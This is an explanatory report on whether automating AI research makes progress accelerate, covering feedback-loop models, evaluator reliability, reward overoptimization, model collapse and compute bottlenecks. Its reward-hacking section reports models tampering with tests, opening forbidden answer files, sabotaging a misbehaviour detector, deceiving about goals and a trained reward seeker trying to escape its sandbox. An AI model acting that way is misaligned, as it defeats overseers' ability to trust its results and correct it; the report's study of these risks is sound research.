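With a feedback gain of 0.5, R never comes near one, yet superintelligence arrives 22 years sooner than without feedback. With a gain of 3, R is barely above one for a while and drops below one well before AGI, but the time to superintelligence still falls by about three-quarters. Fast progress is therefore poor evidence that R is above one. Even in the scenario with the strongest feedback, R falls below one, but only after AI has passed the level of superintelligence.

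The dates mean very little, because Burtsev chose the 24-year baseline to match surveys of experts and says that nobody has directly measured the feedback gain, how steeply difficulty rises or how quickly χ approaches one. He also treats the limit at x = 1 as specific to one approach to AI. A new approach would move the limit outwards, making progress easier again and perhaps starting another period of acceleration.

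### When several loops add up

Laboratories learn from one another, so a loop can run through several of them. Suppose an improvement at either of two laboratories produces 0.7 times as much further improvement there and 0.4 times as much at the other. Alone, each laboratory has a loop gain of 0.7, which is too low to sustain acceleration, but together they have a loop gain of 1.1. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, three organisations that share their advances freely go from AGI to superintelligence in 2.8 years, while three secretive ones take 6.1 years, even though the open group puts a fifth less effort into research.

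AI can improve chips as well as software. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) distinguishes loops through software, chip design and chip production, and adds up their returns. The returns add because gains in software and chips multiply each other. If doubling research effort doubles software efficiency once and chip performance twice, the same budget can run 2 × 4 = 8 times as many AI researchers, which is three doublings.

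Forethought estimates the return, r, at about 1.2 for software and about 4 for chip design, and expects it to be above one for chip production once robots can build the factories. The higher estimate for chip design doesn't mean that its loop runs faster, because r determines only whether a loop accelerates, and a new chip takes far longer to reach the next round than a new training method does.

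Better AI also earns more revenue, which buys more chips. Cunningham and colleagues add this economic loop to their condition, so the research loop no longer has to reach one alone. If the research loop contributes 0.56, the other loops have to contribute 0.44. With k at 6.5, an extra ECI point would contribute that much through training computation alone if it increased spending on that computation by 0.44 / 6.5, or about 7 per cent. Any effect through data, or through computing power for experiments, would lower the required increase. They expect the economic loops to be slower than the research loop.

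*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to the whole economy, where research in one sector can make research in others more productive. Growth in the model becomes explosive if the technological and economic loops together outweigh diminishing returns. Testing this condition requires only labour's share of income, the return to research in each sector and the share of tasks automated by AI.

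In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues calculate that automating just 13 per cent of tasks in every sector would be enough to cause explosive growth. Automating 8 per cent would double the economy's long-run growth rate, so an economy most of the way to the threshold would seem to be in an ordinary boom. Automating a task in chip research contributes about ten times as much towards the threshold as automating one in the production of ordinary goods, because returns in chip research have been so high. In one simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5 per cent of tasks in all other sectors leads to infinite output within six years.

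These figures depend on a strong assumption about how tasks combine. In the basic model, doubling the output of automated tasks always raises total output by the same percentage, however little people produce in the remaining tasks. In practice, the remaining tasks often limit total output. A company with unlimited software and one person who approves releases can release only as fast as that person works. Davidson and colleagues agree that such bottlenecks matter, but show that growth can still explode if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. The 13 per cent threshold then no longer applies, and the outcome depends on the speed of automation. Even without bottlenecks, growth in an economy just past the threshold might take many decades to accelerate noticeably.

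### When only some skills accelerate

All these models reduce AI capability to one number, so they can't represent a fairly likely outcome, in which AI is good enough at AI research to speed up its own development without being good at other work, such as running a hospital. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the wider economy, and only the narrow ones appear in the condition for acceleration.

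Broad capabilities may lag behind algorithmic efficiency if each further gain in efficiency helps them less. Under the Jones equation, growth speeds up when the total elasticity of Ȧ with respect to A is above one. Suppose the total is 1.2, so algorithmic efficiency accelerates, but each 1 per cent gain in efficiency reduces the response of broad capabilities to further gains by 0.3 per cent. The total for broad capabilities is then 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9, so their growth slows while algorithmic efficiency continues to accelerate. This could happen if broad skills need data that better algorithms can't replace, such as records of how patients respond to treatment.

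Amdahl's law can have a similar effect inside AI research. Suppose AI improves only one of two processes that each use half the computation. At the start, a 1 per cent efficiency gain in that process adds about 0.5 per cent overall. Once the process is ten times as efficient, a further 1 per cent gain adds only 0.09 per cent. The loop may accelerate at first and then stall, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Some processes also have little room to improve. A kernel that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at best become twice as fast.

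Spurts seem especially likely while agents remain much better at speeding up code than at inventing methods. But a narrow acceleration might broaden. For instance, while trying to raise a benchmark score, an AI researcher could find a way for models to learn from very few examples, which would help with almost everything.

### Forecasts with different definitions

Forecasts of "recursive self-improvement" are hard to compare because they concern different events. Cunningham and colleagues cite two from people close to the field.

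In August 2025, METR published a pilot study of forecasts about growth in effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. The median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that its growth rate would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting contests, gave 8 per cent. If efficiency triples and training computation quadruples in a normal year, effective compute grows 12-fold. At triple that growth rate, it would grow more than 1,700-fold in a year, as much as in three normal years. The tripling would be visible in the data, but it could happen without self-sustaining acceleration if companies bought enough chips.

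Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, forecast in May 2026 a 60 per cent chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. The forecast is about ability, so it would be correct even if the successor took as long to build as a model does today, or if Anthropic decided to keep people in charge of the work.

In March 2025, Forethought estimated the chance that progress would keep accelerating once AI had fully automated the work of improving AI, which is roughly where Clark's forecast ends. It put the chance at about 50 per cent with software alone, about 75 per cent with chip design included, and about 90 per cent with chip production included as well. Forethought attaches no date to these estimates and assumes that people don't deliberately slow progress.

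Multiplying Clark's 60 per cent by Forethought's 50 per cent gives a 30 per cent chance that AI will be able to build its successor by the end of 2028 and that software alone would then keep progress accelerating. This is only a rough estimate, which combines two people's guesses and a disputed estimate of r. The superforecasters' figure was much lower, at 8 per cent, but they gave it more than a year before METR found that Anthropic's pace had about doubled.

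## Errors in the score and limits of self-generated data

In the last section's models, every measured improvement counts as real. But a loop improves whatever its evaluator scores, so if the score is partly wrong, the next round starts from a worse system than its developers think. A system that learns mostly from its own output can also pass its mistakes on to its successor and gradually stop producing outputs that were already rare.

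### Ranking the evaluators

In their survey of self-improvement research, Chen and colleagues rank evaluators by reliability. The less reliable ones cover more kinds of work.

| Evaluator | What a pass means | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Formal checker, such as Lean | Every step follows from the rules | The formal statement may differ from what people meant |
| Executed tests | The program worked in the cases tried | Other cases may fail, or the program may fit only the tests |
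| Trained judge | The output looks good to a model | The judge has biases and may not understand difficult work |
| The model's own confidence | The model considers its answer likely | Confident mistakes pass |

A theorem prover can run for years without learning from a false proof. Language models used as judges agree with people about 80 per cent of the time, but they tend to prefer longer answers, answers in certain positions and their own writing. A preference for length doesn't cancel out over thousands of verdicts, as random errors largely would, so training against such a judge produces longer answers.

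A model's confidence is the weakest score because the same network produces the answer and judges it. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which rewards tied to confidence most strongly reinforced the mistakes the model was surest about. R-Zero, which trained on its own labels, also got worse after several rounds. In another experiment, models from three companies criticised and revised their own answers for ten rounds. The amount they changed per round fell by 55 per cent, but a single outside check in the third round increased it again.

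The loops with the strongest results, such as AlphaEvolve, use formal checkers or executed tests. Chen and colleagues call this a pattern rather than a measured law, and the reliability of these checks may not fully explain it. Tasks with exact checkers often also take few resources to practise, so these loops get far more attempts.

No such checker exists for choosing research directions. In one test, twelve leading models judged 1,099 research proposals reconstructed from conference submissions and were consistently too optimistic compared with human reviewers. A company that let these models choose its experiments would waste computing power on weak ideas.

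### Why stronger search makes a flawed score worse

Suppose one solution in 10,000 exploits a fault in the tests and gets a perfect score, which legitimate solutions almost never do. A search that tries ten solutions has a 0.1 per cent chance of finding the exploit. With 1,000 tries the chance is 9.5 per cent, and with 100,000 the search is practically certain to find it. A larger search is therefore more likely to select the exploit, even though the tests have not changed. If the system then learns from that solution, it will produce the exploit more often in the next round.

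Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this happens with trained judges. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a large reward model (a network that scores answers) to supply the true score instead. They trained smaller reward models to imitate its preferences, then optimised a language model's answers against these smaller models. One method was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the smaller reward model picks the one it scores highest.

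The true score rose at first and then fell, following

R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n sampling, this divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. α sets how quickly the true score rises at first, and β sets how quickly errors in the imitation cancel the gain. The true score peaks at α²/(4β), when d = α/(2β).

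The table uses invented values, with α at 1 and β at 0.25.

| Answers to choose from, n | Distance, d | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The imitation's own score keeps rising as n grows. A developer who saw only that score would choose from 60,000 answers and get a lower true score than by choosing from ten. Halving β would double the best achievable true score and move the peak to about 24 million answers, so a better evaluator helps more when the search is stronger.

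Gao and colleagues chose this formula using searches of up to 1,000 answers and found that it predicted the results for up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the true score followed d(α − β ln d), which also rises and then falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same curve in methods that learn directly from preferences, so the problem also occurs without a separate reward model.

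Luck explains only part of the shortfall. If a score is the true quality plus random noise, and the two vary equally, about half of the apparent gain is real. Under the simple assumptions that Gao and colleagues examined, noise alone would never make the true score fall. It would fall only if the search found answers that the imitation systematically overrates.

Larger reward models and more preference data both raised the true score. But *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the 2022 experiments gave no explicit law for the amount of data, so a developer who doubles the strength of a search can't use them to calculate how many more human judgements to collect.

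### Reward hacking in frontier training

Reward hacking means scoring well on an evaluator without doing what it was meant to measure. Models can learn to do this without being told to cheat. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four training games with hidden loopholes that models often learned to exploit. In another experiment, the start-up Goodfire gave models maths puzzles and a file of answers that it told them not to open. Booth, in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, reports that after ordinary training the models opened it almost every time. The training rewarded correct answers regardless of how the models got them.

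Current AI agents tamper with tests or write programs that work only on the tested cases. According to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI September 2026* (2026), they sometimes do so while repeating, in their written reasoning, an instruction not to cheat.

A model that learns to cheat can also start to misbehave in other ways. In 2025, Anthropic gave a model hints about reward hacks and trained it in real programming environments. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that the model also began to deceive people about its goals. When researchers asked it to help write code for the study, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misbehaviour. In a loop where models help build the next evaluator, such a tool could let the fault go undetected in later rounds too.

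Telling the model during training that reward hacks were allowed greatly reduced the wider misbehaviour, while strict warnings made it worse. The researchers think this is because a model with permission to cheat doesn't learn to connect cheating with deceit and sabotage.

Anthropic had similar trouble in its commercial training. In February 2026, it noticed that Mythos Preview was writing comments to a reviewer who didn't exist. The model had also learned to add many caveats, because a reward meant to encourage honesty gave it points for them. Anthropic returned to a version from three days earlier and changed the training. Xataka's *Anthropic detuvo el entrenamiento de su nueva IA por una sencilla razón* (2026) explains that by spring the company was creating training environments faster than it could check them. An environment consists of a task, the tools for doing it and a way of scoring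 the result. Warnings piled up, and human reviewers dismissed some real faults as false alarms.

In April, Anthropic stopped changing its environments for about a month and reviewed them all. More than 10 per cent had a problem, such as a possible reward hack, a broken task or wrong settings, according to ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* (2026).

*Training a misaligned reward seeker* describes a model that Anthropic researchers deliberately trained on 80 exploitable environments to see what such faults could do. In simulations, the model tried to escape from its isolated computer, attack other systems and rewrite its own reward function. Neither the same model before this training nor Anthropic's released models did anything comparable.

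The damage was oddly specific, though. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* (2026) notes that the model still refused harmful requests from ordinary users, but complied when the prompt said its work would be graded and a grader was clearly visible. This is fairly reassuring for everyday use, but much less so for automated AI research, where nearly every task has a score.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested whether reinforcement learning itself makes models care more about the grader. They took several versions of OpenAI's o3 from one training run without safety training, and made two copies of each. One copy learned from invented documents that graders reward a compact way of writing Python, while users or developers prefer ordinary loops. The other copy learned the reverse. The grader gap is

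share of compact code in the first copy − share in the second

If the first copy writes compact code 80 per cent of the time and the second 30 per cent, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. The measured gap tended to grow from early to late versions, while the gaps between other authorities stayed near zero. Late in training, whether the model kept a promise not to use a forbidden tool also depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. The evidence comes from one run of an older model, but the measure passed a useful check, rising from 33 to 86 points for one coding style in a model that other researchers had trained to cheat.

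More varied training may strengthen this tendency. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a mathematical framework for why some traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, at fixed computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as working out what the grader rewards. If 1,000 updates are spread evenly over ten environments, a trick that works in only one of them gets 100 updates of practice. Over 500 environments it gets two, while a strategy that works in all of them still gets 1,000. *Physics of RL* reached a similar result in a toy model, which can show the direction of the effect but not its size in a commercial training run. If the prediction is right, developers face a trade-off, because loops also need varied tasks to keep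 learning.

*Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* (Kumari) reports that OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test in July 2026 looked for information about how it was scored. But *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Goodfire also reduced cheating by penalising the patterns inside the network that accompany cheating, although only in models about 1/300th the size of the leading ones.

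A lower rate of cheating on tests is harder to interpret if models can tell when they are being tested. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that a test that seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. However, in a recent OpenAI study, models that did better on a test also tended to do better in real use, so such tests are still somewhat useful.

### Model collapse

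Repeated training on a model's own output can cause damage even when the model doesn't exploit errors in the score. Chen and colleagues summarise the best-known result, which Shumailov and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024. In this result, called model collapse, models trained repeatedly on earlier models' output lost the rarest kinds of data first, and their output eventually degenerated.

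Suppose 1 per cent of the texts in a large collection are about a rare disease. A model learns from 100 texts drawn at random and writes new ones in the proportions it saw. Its successor learns from 100 of those, and so on. The chance that the first sample contains nothing about the disease is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. If that happens, no later model can learn about the disease. The first sample may instead contain two such texts, which doubles the topic's share, but a later sample can still contain none.

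| Rounds | Chance that the topic has disappeared |
|---|---|
| 1 | 37% |
| 2 | 53% |
| 5 | 73% |
| 10 | 84% |

A topic that starts with half the texts is almost certain to survive ten rounds. The model can therefore seem fine on common questions while it loses the information needed for unusual ones. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) attributes collapse to this gradual loss of information about the real data. Larger samples slow the loss. With 1,000 texts per round, the chance of losing the rare topic in the first round is only about 0.004 per cent.

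In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied that collapse depends on throwing away the old data. It does not occur if models train on the original data together with all the synthetic data produced so far.

The reason is easiest to see with a model that only has to estimate an average. Each round, it generates n new data points with variance σ² around its current estimate, and its successor calculates a new average. If new data replace the old, each round adds a random error with variance σ²/n, so the total after t rounds is tσ²/n. If all data stay in the pool, the batch from round t makes up only 1/t of it, and adds only 1/t² as much variance. The total is then

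(σ²/n)(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) < (π²/6)(σ²/n) ≈ 1.64σ²/n

After 100 rounds, replacing the data gives 100 times the original error variance, while keeping them gives 1.63 times.

The error is bounded, but it doesn't fall. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) points out that a model trained on the growing mixture of real and synthetic data can end up worse than one trained only on the real data, because synthetic data come to dominate the mixture. AI companies have no reason to delete their human text, so they can avoid full collapse. The harder task is to make synthetic data that improve a model.

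### Filtering by an outside check

A filter can make a model's own answers more useful for training if it accepts a larger share of the correct answers than of the wrong ones. If a model is right 60 per cent of the time, training on its unfiltered answers brings no improvement on average. A test that accepts 95 per cent of correct answers and 20 per cent of wrong ones produces a training set that is 88 per cent correct. A judge that misses the same errors as the model might accept 95 per cent of both, which leaves the training set 60 per cent correct. If the judge accepts confident mistakes more often than correct answers, that figure can fall below 60 per cent.

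Filtering by final answer also lets through lucky guesses with faulty reasoning. Checking each step catches more of them, but Chen and colleagues note that labeling the steps takes a lot of human work.

A filter can only remove data, so it can't bring back the rare disease once the model has stopped writing about it. It may speed up the loss of variety if it mostly keeps typical answers. Systems that write their own problems can also lose variety, because the problem-writer settles on the few types of problem that earn a reward. When copies of a language model talk to each other for long enough, their conversations drift towards the same few themes, whatever the starting topic. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which self-play collapsed by default unless researchers controlled both which data entered training and what tied the reward to reality.

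### What has to come from outside

The outside information a loop needs depends on what it is meant to learn. In Go or formal mathematics, the rules determine every answer, so a system with an exact checker can keep finding new answers without new observations. But a system needs measurements to learn how a material behaves, and people's reactions to learn what they want.

As in the training of reasoning models, a system learns little from even an exact check if the result is predictable. A right-or-wrong result carries 1 bit of information on average when the two outcomes are equally likely, but only 0.08 bits when the system is right 99 per cent of the time.

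Chen and colleagues' survey includes a theoretical result that models degenerate if the share of information from outside shrinks towards zero. Nobody knows how much outside information is enough to prevent this. The amount probably varies a great deal between tasks, and a company could measure it by training the same model with different amounts of outside checking.

The goal may also need an outside check. A loop with an accurate score and varied data can still keep working on a question that no longer matters. In one set of physics simulations, AI agents found the correct answer while defending an explanation that their own data contradicted. This would count as a success under a score that covered only the answer.

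### Human text and training environments

AI companies have enlarged their training sets much faster than people write new text. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that there were about 300 trillion tokens of public human text, and that companies would use all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. Progress needn't stop then, since reinforcement learning on checkable tasks uses little new human text, though it does need a large number of environments.

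Environments take a lot of work to make. IBTimes UK's *David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore* explains that researchers still have to define the tasks, write the checkers and arrange the problems in a useful order, and may have to do all of this again for a new skill. Even when automated, the work can take a lot of computation. AlphaProof used more computation to translate its problems than to run its main training loop.

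Checking environments also takes a lot of human work. If 100 of 1,000 environments are faulty, a program that catches 80 per cent of the faulty ones and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the sound ones raises 125 alerts. People have to review every alert, and the program still misses 20 faulty environments. At the same rates, 10,000 environments would produce 1,250 alerts and 200 missed faults. Anthropic's backlog suggests that the work of checking is already a practical limit.

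The supply of good data matters even more if most algorithmic progress is really data progress, as the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues. On his view, newer models need less computation mainly because they train on better data, rather than because they have better designs or learning methods. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of text prediction had halved about every eight months, which is close to the threefold yearly gain in Cunningham and colleagues' calculation.

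The halving time doesn't settle the argument, because better data would also reduce the computation needed. A clearer test would be to train an old design on new data and a new design on old data. Suppose the old design needs 100 units of computation with old data and 30 with new data, while the new design needs 60 with old data. Then the new data cut the computation by a factor of 3.3, and the new design cut it by a factor of 1.7. ASI-Evolve's results somewhat support Millidge's view, since its rules for cleaning text raised scores by about four times as many points as its best attention layer did. But the two gains were measured on different models and tests, and some designs show their full value only in much larger training runs.

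AI can relieve several of these shortages by cleaning text, writing problems and looking for faults in environments. *RLAnything* (2026) improved the reward model and adapted the environments while the main model trained. Each addition raised the main model's results, including on tasks unlike those in training. The company Induction Labs let a model explore a computer terminal by itself, and the model reached up to five times as many different situations as a fixed strategy. A second model, at that stage trained only on this experience, beat GPT-5.6 Sol at predicting how a terminal would respond.

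This works well for software because a computer can run the commands and show what happens. A simulator of a disease or a factory is only as good as the measurements used to build it, and a model can't supply missing measurements by generating more examples. AI can choose better experiments and questions, but someone or something still has to observe whether the patients recovered or the machine failed.

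## Computing power for experiments and the time a cycle takes

To find out whether a new AI training method works, a company has to train a model with it, which occupies chips for hours or weeks. If AI could do the work of any number of researchers but the company had no more chips for experiments, the company would soon have far more ideas than it could test. Whether progress then accelerated would depend on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments. Some models of an intelligence explosion leave this question out, as *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) explicitly does.

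### Substitutes and complements

Economists often describe such a trade-off with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

F is research effort, K is experimental compute and L is research labour, whether human or artificial. The weight γ sets how much compute counts. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above one and complements if it is below one. When σ is one, the formula becomes K^γ · L^(1−γ).

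Let γ be 0.5 and let both inputs start at 1, so that F is also 1. Now raise research labour a hundredfold and keep computing power fixed. If σ is 2,

F = (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × √100)² = 5.5² = 30.25

If σ is 0.5,

F = 1 / (0.5/1 + 0.5/100) = 1.98

| Research labour | Substitutes, σ = 2 | In between, σ = 1 | Complements, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.46 | 1.41 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 30.3 | 10 | 1.98 |
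| 10,000 | 2,550 | 100 | 2.00 |

If researchers and computing power are complements, even an infinite number of researchers could only double the research effort, whereas there is no ceiling if they are substitutes. The two cases would be hard to tell apart early on, because a company that had only doubled its research labour would see a gain of 33 to 46 per cent either way, as the first row shows.

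### Two opposite estimates

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ from companies' behaviour. Computation has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies respond by using far more computation per researcher, the two inputs are probably substitutes. More exactly, when wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of computation, a company that minimises its costs raises its computation per researcher by σ per cent.

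The data contain 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. In the first version of the analysis, the estimate of σ was 2.58, so a large supply of artificial researchers could make up for fixed computing power.

The second version replaced the amount of computation with the number of experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its largest models. The estimate of σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, additional researchers would not speed up progress without more experiments. Progress on fixed chips could then accelerate only if improvements got easier to find as algorithms got better. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, because in that case even a fixed team of people could have caused an explosion.

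The answers differ because computation got cheaper while large experiments got more expensive. Suppose the price of computation falls tenfold while the leading models need 100 times as much of it. An experiment the size of the latest model then costs ten times as much as it used to. If companies keep spending more on computing, this is a switch to the cheaper input under the first version, but under the second it is a sign that they can't do without large experiments, even at a higher price.

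Neither estimate deserves much weight. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. That assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant. Once the second version controls for training computation, only staff numbers are left to explain, and those include people who do no research. The first estimate is also unstable. Calculating computing prices differently lowered it from 2.58, which implies substitutes, to 0.89, which implies complements.

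Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, perhaps using AI agents as the labour to save money. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power or both. Judging by the table, it would help to ask about a hundredfold increase as well, because the answers for a doubling would be too close together.

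### How much computing power experiments use

Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that OpenAI used most of its computing power in 2024 for experiments, rather than for serving users or training released models. In a follow-up, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) put OpenAI's spending on research and development computing at about $5 billion that year, of which about a tenth paid for the final training runs of released models. The rest went to tests at various scales, synthetic training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

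Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, published their computing costs when they went public in January 2026, so Denain and Wu could check whether OpenAI was unusual.

| Company | Computing for research and development | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |

The shares are rough because Denain and Wu had to estimate the cost of each training run from its size. They are also shares of spending rather than computation. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so their share of computation is probably smaller than their share of spending.

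These figures are hard to reconcile with the fixed one-third ratio behind the estimates of σ. OpenAI seems to have spent about nine times as much on other research computing as on final runs, although the two sources may separate research from training differently. Using the wrong ratio would have little effect on the estimates if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody has shown that it did.

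AI agents also use a lot of computing power for experiments. METR (2026) found that experiments made up about 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most of its agent runs on the NanoGPT speedrun. METR thought its setup was probably wasteful, since each agent had constant access to four powerful servers.

High spending on experiments shows that a shortage of chips would affect most of what an AI company does before it trains a new model. It doesn't show whether experiments complement researchers, because a company would also buy many experiments if they were a cheap substitute for careful thought.

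### Improvements that pay off only at large scale

The size of the experiments may matter as much as their number. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain Ho and colleagues' estimate that language model training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models, removed one improvement at a time, and measured how much more computation each weakened model needed to reach the same accuracy. Most improvements had less than a twofold effect on efficiency. All of them together, including the switch to the Transformer, made training 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped.

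Most of the missing progress seems to come from changes that help large models more than small ones. Gundlach and colleagues compared Transformers with LSTMs, the type of network that language models commonly used before. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computation to reach an easy target and about a 29th to reach a harder one. Extending this trend to the computation typical of notable models in 2023 gives a 352-fold saving. A better balance between model size and the amount of training text contributes another factor of 3.7, and this gain also grows with scale.

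Together they could account for a factor of 3,360, or 11.7 doublings. About 10.3 of those doublings came from the two changes that depend on scale. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), where Ho and colleagues published the larger estimate, had found this kind of scale dependence negligible.

Given this result, a company with fixed chips might lose much of the benefit that better algorithms used to bring. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the findings as efficiency improving about 2.5-fold a year at large scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If the slower rate is the better guide to progress without larger computers, the loop gain from the last section falls from 0.56 to about 0.21.

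Second, the company might overlook its best ideas. Suppose a new design saves no computation in a small experiment, but its advantage grows with the fifth root of the computation used. In a run a million times as large, it would be about 16 times as efficient as the old design. A team with only enough computing power for the small experiment would reject it.

Scale dependence also makes algorithmic progress hard to define. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large models that use a mixture of experts, a design that activates only part of the network for each piece of text. The models' efficiency seems to grow by 63 per cent a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at about twice that of ordinary Transformers. The inventions are the same in both comparisons, so a company could report rapid algorithmic progress for years while only its computers improved.

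The experiments used models with no more than 29 million parameters, and the factor of 352 depends on extending their trend far beyond that scale. More careful tuning might also have improved the LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues found that the two large changes still explained most of the progress when they made the difference between the trends a quarter larger or smaller. Their study stops at 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning, which has mattered a great deal since. Researchers with a fixed supply of chips might also switch to methods that suit small runs.

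### What past growth in computing can show

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) shows that if experimental compute were the only input to algorithmic progress, METR's time horizon would grow in proportion to computing power. Halving the growth rate of computing power would then halve that of the horizon. The paper applies this to OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows around 2028. Under those projections, AI would reach a time horizon of one month in 2033, whereas the earlier trend implied 2029. For a one-month horizon at an 80 per cent success rate, the delay would be seven years.

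The forecast dates are already doubtful. The time horizon was doubling every seven months at the time of the forecast, and METR's latest figure is 3.6 months. If computing power were the only input, its growth rate would have had to nearly double. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not cause the recent acceleration at Anthropic. This is some evidence that better research labour also matters, although computing power for experiments may have grown faster too.

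Supporters of a software-only explosion also argue more broadly from history that a lack of computing power does not strictly limit research. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation used to train notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year, which amounts to more than a millionfold over ten years. Researchers a decade ago therefore had a tiny fraction of today's computing power. If this had strictly limited their research, they should have achieved very little, yet progress did not stall, and the Transformer dates from that period.

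This is a good argument against the idea that research needs some fixed, large amount of computation. It's weaker against the second version of Whitfill and Wu's model, because the leading AI models of the time were also tiny, so researchers could run experiments close to full size. Computing power was also growing rapidly throughout, so no period in this history shows what happens when that growth stops.

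### Getting more from the same chips

If small experiments predict the results of large ones, a company needs fewer large ones. It can run 1,000 tests at a thousandth of full size with the computation that one full-size experiment uses. The NanoGPT speedrun has produced at least one clear example. Its contributors developed Muon, a method for adjusting a network's parameters during training, on a very small model, where it cut training time by 21 per cent. Companies have since used it to train models with up to a trillion parameters.

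In the complements example, with research labour at 100, ten times as many useful experiments would raise research effort from 1.98 to 18.2, but research effort would then have a new ceiling of 20. For research to keep accelerating on fixed chips, AI would have to keep getting better at predicting the results of large experiments from ever smaller tests. More efficient training helps less than one might expect. It reduces the computing power each experiment needs, but if the company uses the same efficiency to train a more capable model, full-size experiments also become more demanding.

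Better choices also save computation. For the team in the earlier example, whose ideas succeed 5 per cent of the time, perfect judgement could make the same chips up to 20 times as productive. Agents are still far from that, since they rarely improve on a researcher's strong choices. They may do better at reducing waste. Denain and Wu list failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs among the reasons experiments use chips inefficiently, and agents can monitor for these problems overnight.

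More efficient inference (the running of finished models) could also free computing power for experiments. Suppose half of a company's research chips run agents and the other half run experiments. If agents need half as much computation, the company can move a quarter of all its chips to experiments and run 50 per cent more of them. Cunningham and colleagues also treat inference as a separate feedback loop, in which better agents find ways to run agents with less computation, so the same chips can run more of them. This loop adds to the main one, so it could push the total past the threshold for acceleration when the main loop alone would fall short.

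Gains like these multiply. If agents doubled the useful share of chip time, better judgement doubled the success rate and more efficient inference allowed 50 per cent more experiments, the company would make six times as many discoveries on the same chips. Such a large burst of progress would be hard to repeat, because neither the useful share of chip time nor the success rate can exceed 100 per cent.

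### When agents run out of easy gains

Extra agents may stop being useful even if computing power is plentiful. Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare research to picking apples in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*. A robot picks the low apples quickly and cheaply but can't reach the rest, while a person is slower and can reach them all. The share of apples left on the tree is

λe^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − λ)e^(−r_H·x_H)

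Here λ is the share of apples within the robot's reach. x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which each finds unpicked apples. The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high ones.

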